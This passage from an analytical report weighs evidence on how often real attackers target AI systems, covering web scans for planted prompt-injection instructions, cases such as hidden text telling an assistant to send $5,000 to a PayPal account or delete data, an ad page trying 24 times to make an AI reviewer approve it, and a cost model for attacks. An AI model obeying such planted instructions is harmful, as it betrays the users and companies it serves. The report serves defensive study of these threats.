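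Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because many criminals may have learned from a model's answers even if none has ever computed a gradient. For example, a phisher who puts up ten versions of a page and copies whichever is still online the next day is using the detector as a guide without computing anything. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a similar attacker, who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one.

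*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see inside these systems and aren't meant to query them, and the features the systems measure are hard to change separately. This is a good reason to expect few such attacks on networks, but it doesn't apply to antivirus software that anyone can buy. The paper's claim that no real attacker has used gradients comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence.

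Amy Chang, who leads research on AI threats at Cisco, gives another reason why attacks might stay hidden. In *AI "Falls" When You Keep Talking to It*, an interview for the Japanese site @IT (Tabuchi, 2026), she says that state-backed groups try to keep their access for a long time, which makes their activity hard to see from outside. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such groups attack models.

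Experts could get better evidence by checking a random sample of the inputs that a detector accepted. If they check N inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3/N of all accepted inputs. For a sample of 3,000 pages, that limit is one in 1,000. To rule out a rate of ten per million, the rate in the earlier example of false alarms, they would have to check 300,000 pages, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes a page.

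A cheaper method would start from harmful inputs discovered in some other way, such as through a victim's complaint. Investigators could run each one through the version of the model in use at the time and through several unrelated models. A crude trick should fool many of them to a similar degree, so a change that lowered the score much more on the victim's model would suggest that someone had tuned the input against it. This test would miss some guided attacks, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Finding the tools used to search for such inputs on a criminal's seized computer would be more direct proof.

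### Scans for planted instructions

Planted instructions are easier to count, at least on public websites. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It looked for typical phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each passage, and then had people review the results. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection.

Much of the rest was harmless or mildly manipulative. Some site owners told assistants to change their tone, recommend a business or stay away. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files, but these were mostly simple, and many looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. It saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

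The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of pages, so this could mean a rise from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The scan misses unusual wording, most social media and anything behind a login. It also excludes private emails and documents, which an attacker would use to reach an office assistant. It does not show whether any assistant followed the malicious text.

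*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming. It describes 12 cases, including one in which hidden text instructed an assistant to send $5,000 to the attacker's PayPal account, and concludes that attackers are now using such instructions. Across all its findings, the most common aims were to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past AI moderation (9.5%).

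Unit 42 gives no totals either, but its figures suggest a minimum of roughly 250 pages. Addresses ending in .dev made up 4.3% of the pages and those ending in .org 4.0%. With fewer than 250 pages, a difference of even one page would be larger than the gap between those percentages.

The two companies may be describing much the same material. Unit 42 grades severity by the action requested, so it rates a hidden comment instructing an AI to delete its database as critical, even on an obscure website. Google judged such commands unlikely to succeed. Neither company reports that an assistant deleted anything.

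In December 2025, Unit 42 found the scam advertisement listed in the table of cases, a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. This was a serious criminal attempt. Unit 42 calls it the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but later says it knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in use.

Forcepoint, another security company, also searched live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten of the planted instructions the company found. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some people are sharing tools.

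The best figure for email comes from an engineer at Sublime Security, who told IT Brew in May 2026 that in one week he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. He had not seen the technique work. Sublime can count only the messages it catches, and attackers who add padding blindly are not using the victim's model.

All these companies have something to sell. Unit 42's article lists four Palo Alto products as protection, and Forcepoint and Sublime also sell security products. Google's incentives are mixed, since it sells security services but also wants customers to trust Gemini.

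### Threat reports and MITRE's case studies

The large AI companies' threat reports mostly cover attackers who use AI as a tool, rather than attacks that turn a victim's own AI against it. Google's 2025 tracker lists only one piece of malware that used a victim's own assistants, the one from the Nx attack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports concentrate on people who misuse their services. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, but the group ran Claude itself and did not take over the victims' assistants. Microsoft's search of email for hidden instructions is closer to the subject, but the phishing it found was aimed at filters.

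A provider can see the prompts sent to its service, so it can easily spot an account that asks for malware. An injection is harder to spot because it arrives in a legitimate customer's traffic. The provider also sees nothing if an attacker runs an open model privately, as Chang points out. A provider gains credit for banning criminals but has little reason to publicise successful attacks on its own customers' assistants.

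MITRE's ATLAS had 33 case studies in October 2025. MITRE marks each case as an incident or an exercise, and some, such as Proof Pudding, are exercises. EC-Council, which sells security training, puts the number of case studies at 57 and calls them all "real-world". The growth of the list is weak evidence of more attacks, because MITRE (2026) says it has also expanded its content and sped up its reporting.

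Even the share of cases marked as incidents would not show how common attacks are, because MITRE chooses cases to illustrate techniques, researchers want to publish their results, and companies that suffer an attack often prefer not to disclose it. An incident in ATLAS may also involve a model unrelated to the victim. Nine of the 22 cases in the table above involve real attackers, but that share likewise mainly reflects what people have chosen to publish.

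### Passwords, permissions and cost

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker will choose the cheapest way to reach their goal. Chang similarly thinks attacks on AI systems are still uncommon more because of economics and opportunity than because of technical difficulty. Ordinary criminals want quick profits, and some attacks, such as tampering with a model or its training data, first require a high level of access.

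The average cost of a successful attack is

cost per success = (F / n + c) / p

where F is the cost of developing the method, n is how many attempts the attacker can make before it stops working, c is the cost of each attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of stealing from the insurer, assuming that each success is worth the same.

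| Method | F | c | p | Cost per success, n = 10 | Cost per success, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy stolen staff passwords | $0 | $100 | 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Search for claims that evade the fraud classifier | $30,000 | $100 | 50% | $6,200 | $260 |
| Email instructions to an assistant that can send files | $1,000 | $1 | 1% | $10,100 | $200 |

With these figures, passwords are cheapest for a small number of attempts, and attacks on models are cheaper only if the method keeps working. The insurer can make n smaller by retraining the classifier or blocking the emails once it recognises them. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, says in a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with nothing obvious in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. If the attacks shared an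 obvious feature, a defender could block them all at once.

Conventional methods can also simply work better. In the Nx attack, the ordinary script stole far more than the victims' assistants did.

Wide permissions can reverse the comparison. If the insurer's assistant can only summarise emails for the claims handler, a planted instruction cannot make it send a customer's file to the attacker, so p is zero. Once the assistant can open files and send mail, p rises, though the attacker's email takes no more effort to write. Chang is particularly worried about agents connected to a company's email, shared files and business systems, sometimes with more access than any employee.

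The attack on Meta's support assistant took only a simple request, which shows how easy such attacks can be. Chang says that the hijacked accounts led to profits of more than $1 million, but she gives no source, and Cisco sells products for securing AI.

Google expects planted instructions to become more common and more sophisticated for similar reasons. It says that in the past, AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably, even when an attacker controlled them. Assistants can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets. Attackers are also using agents to automate their work, so each attempt takes less effort.
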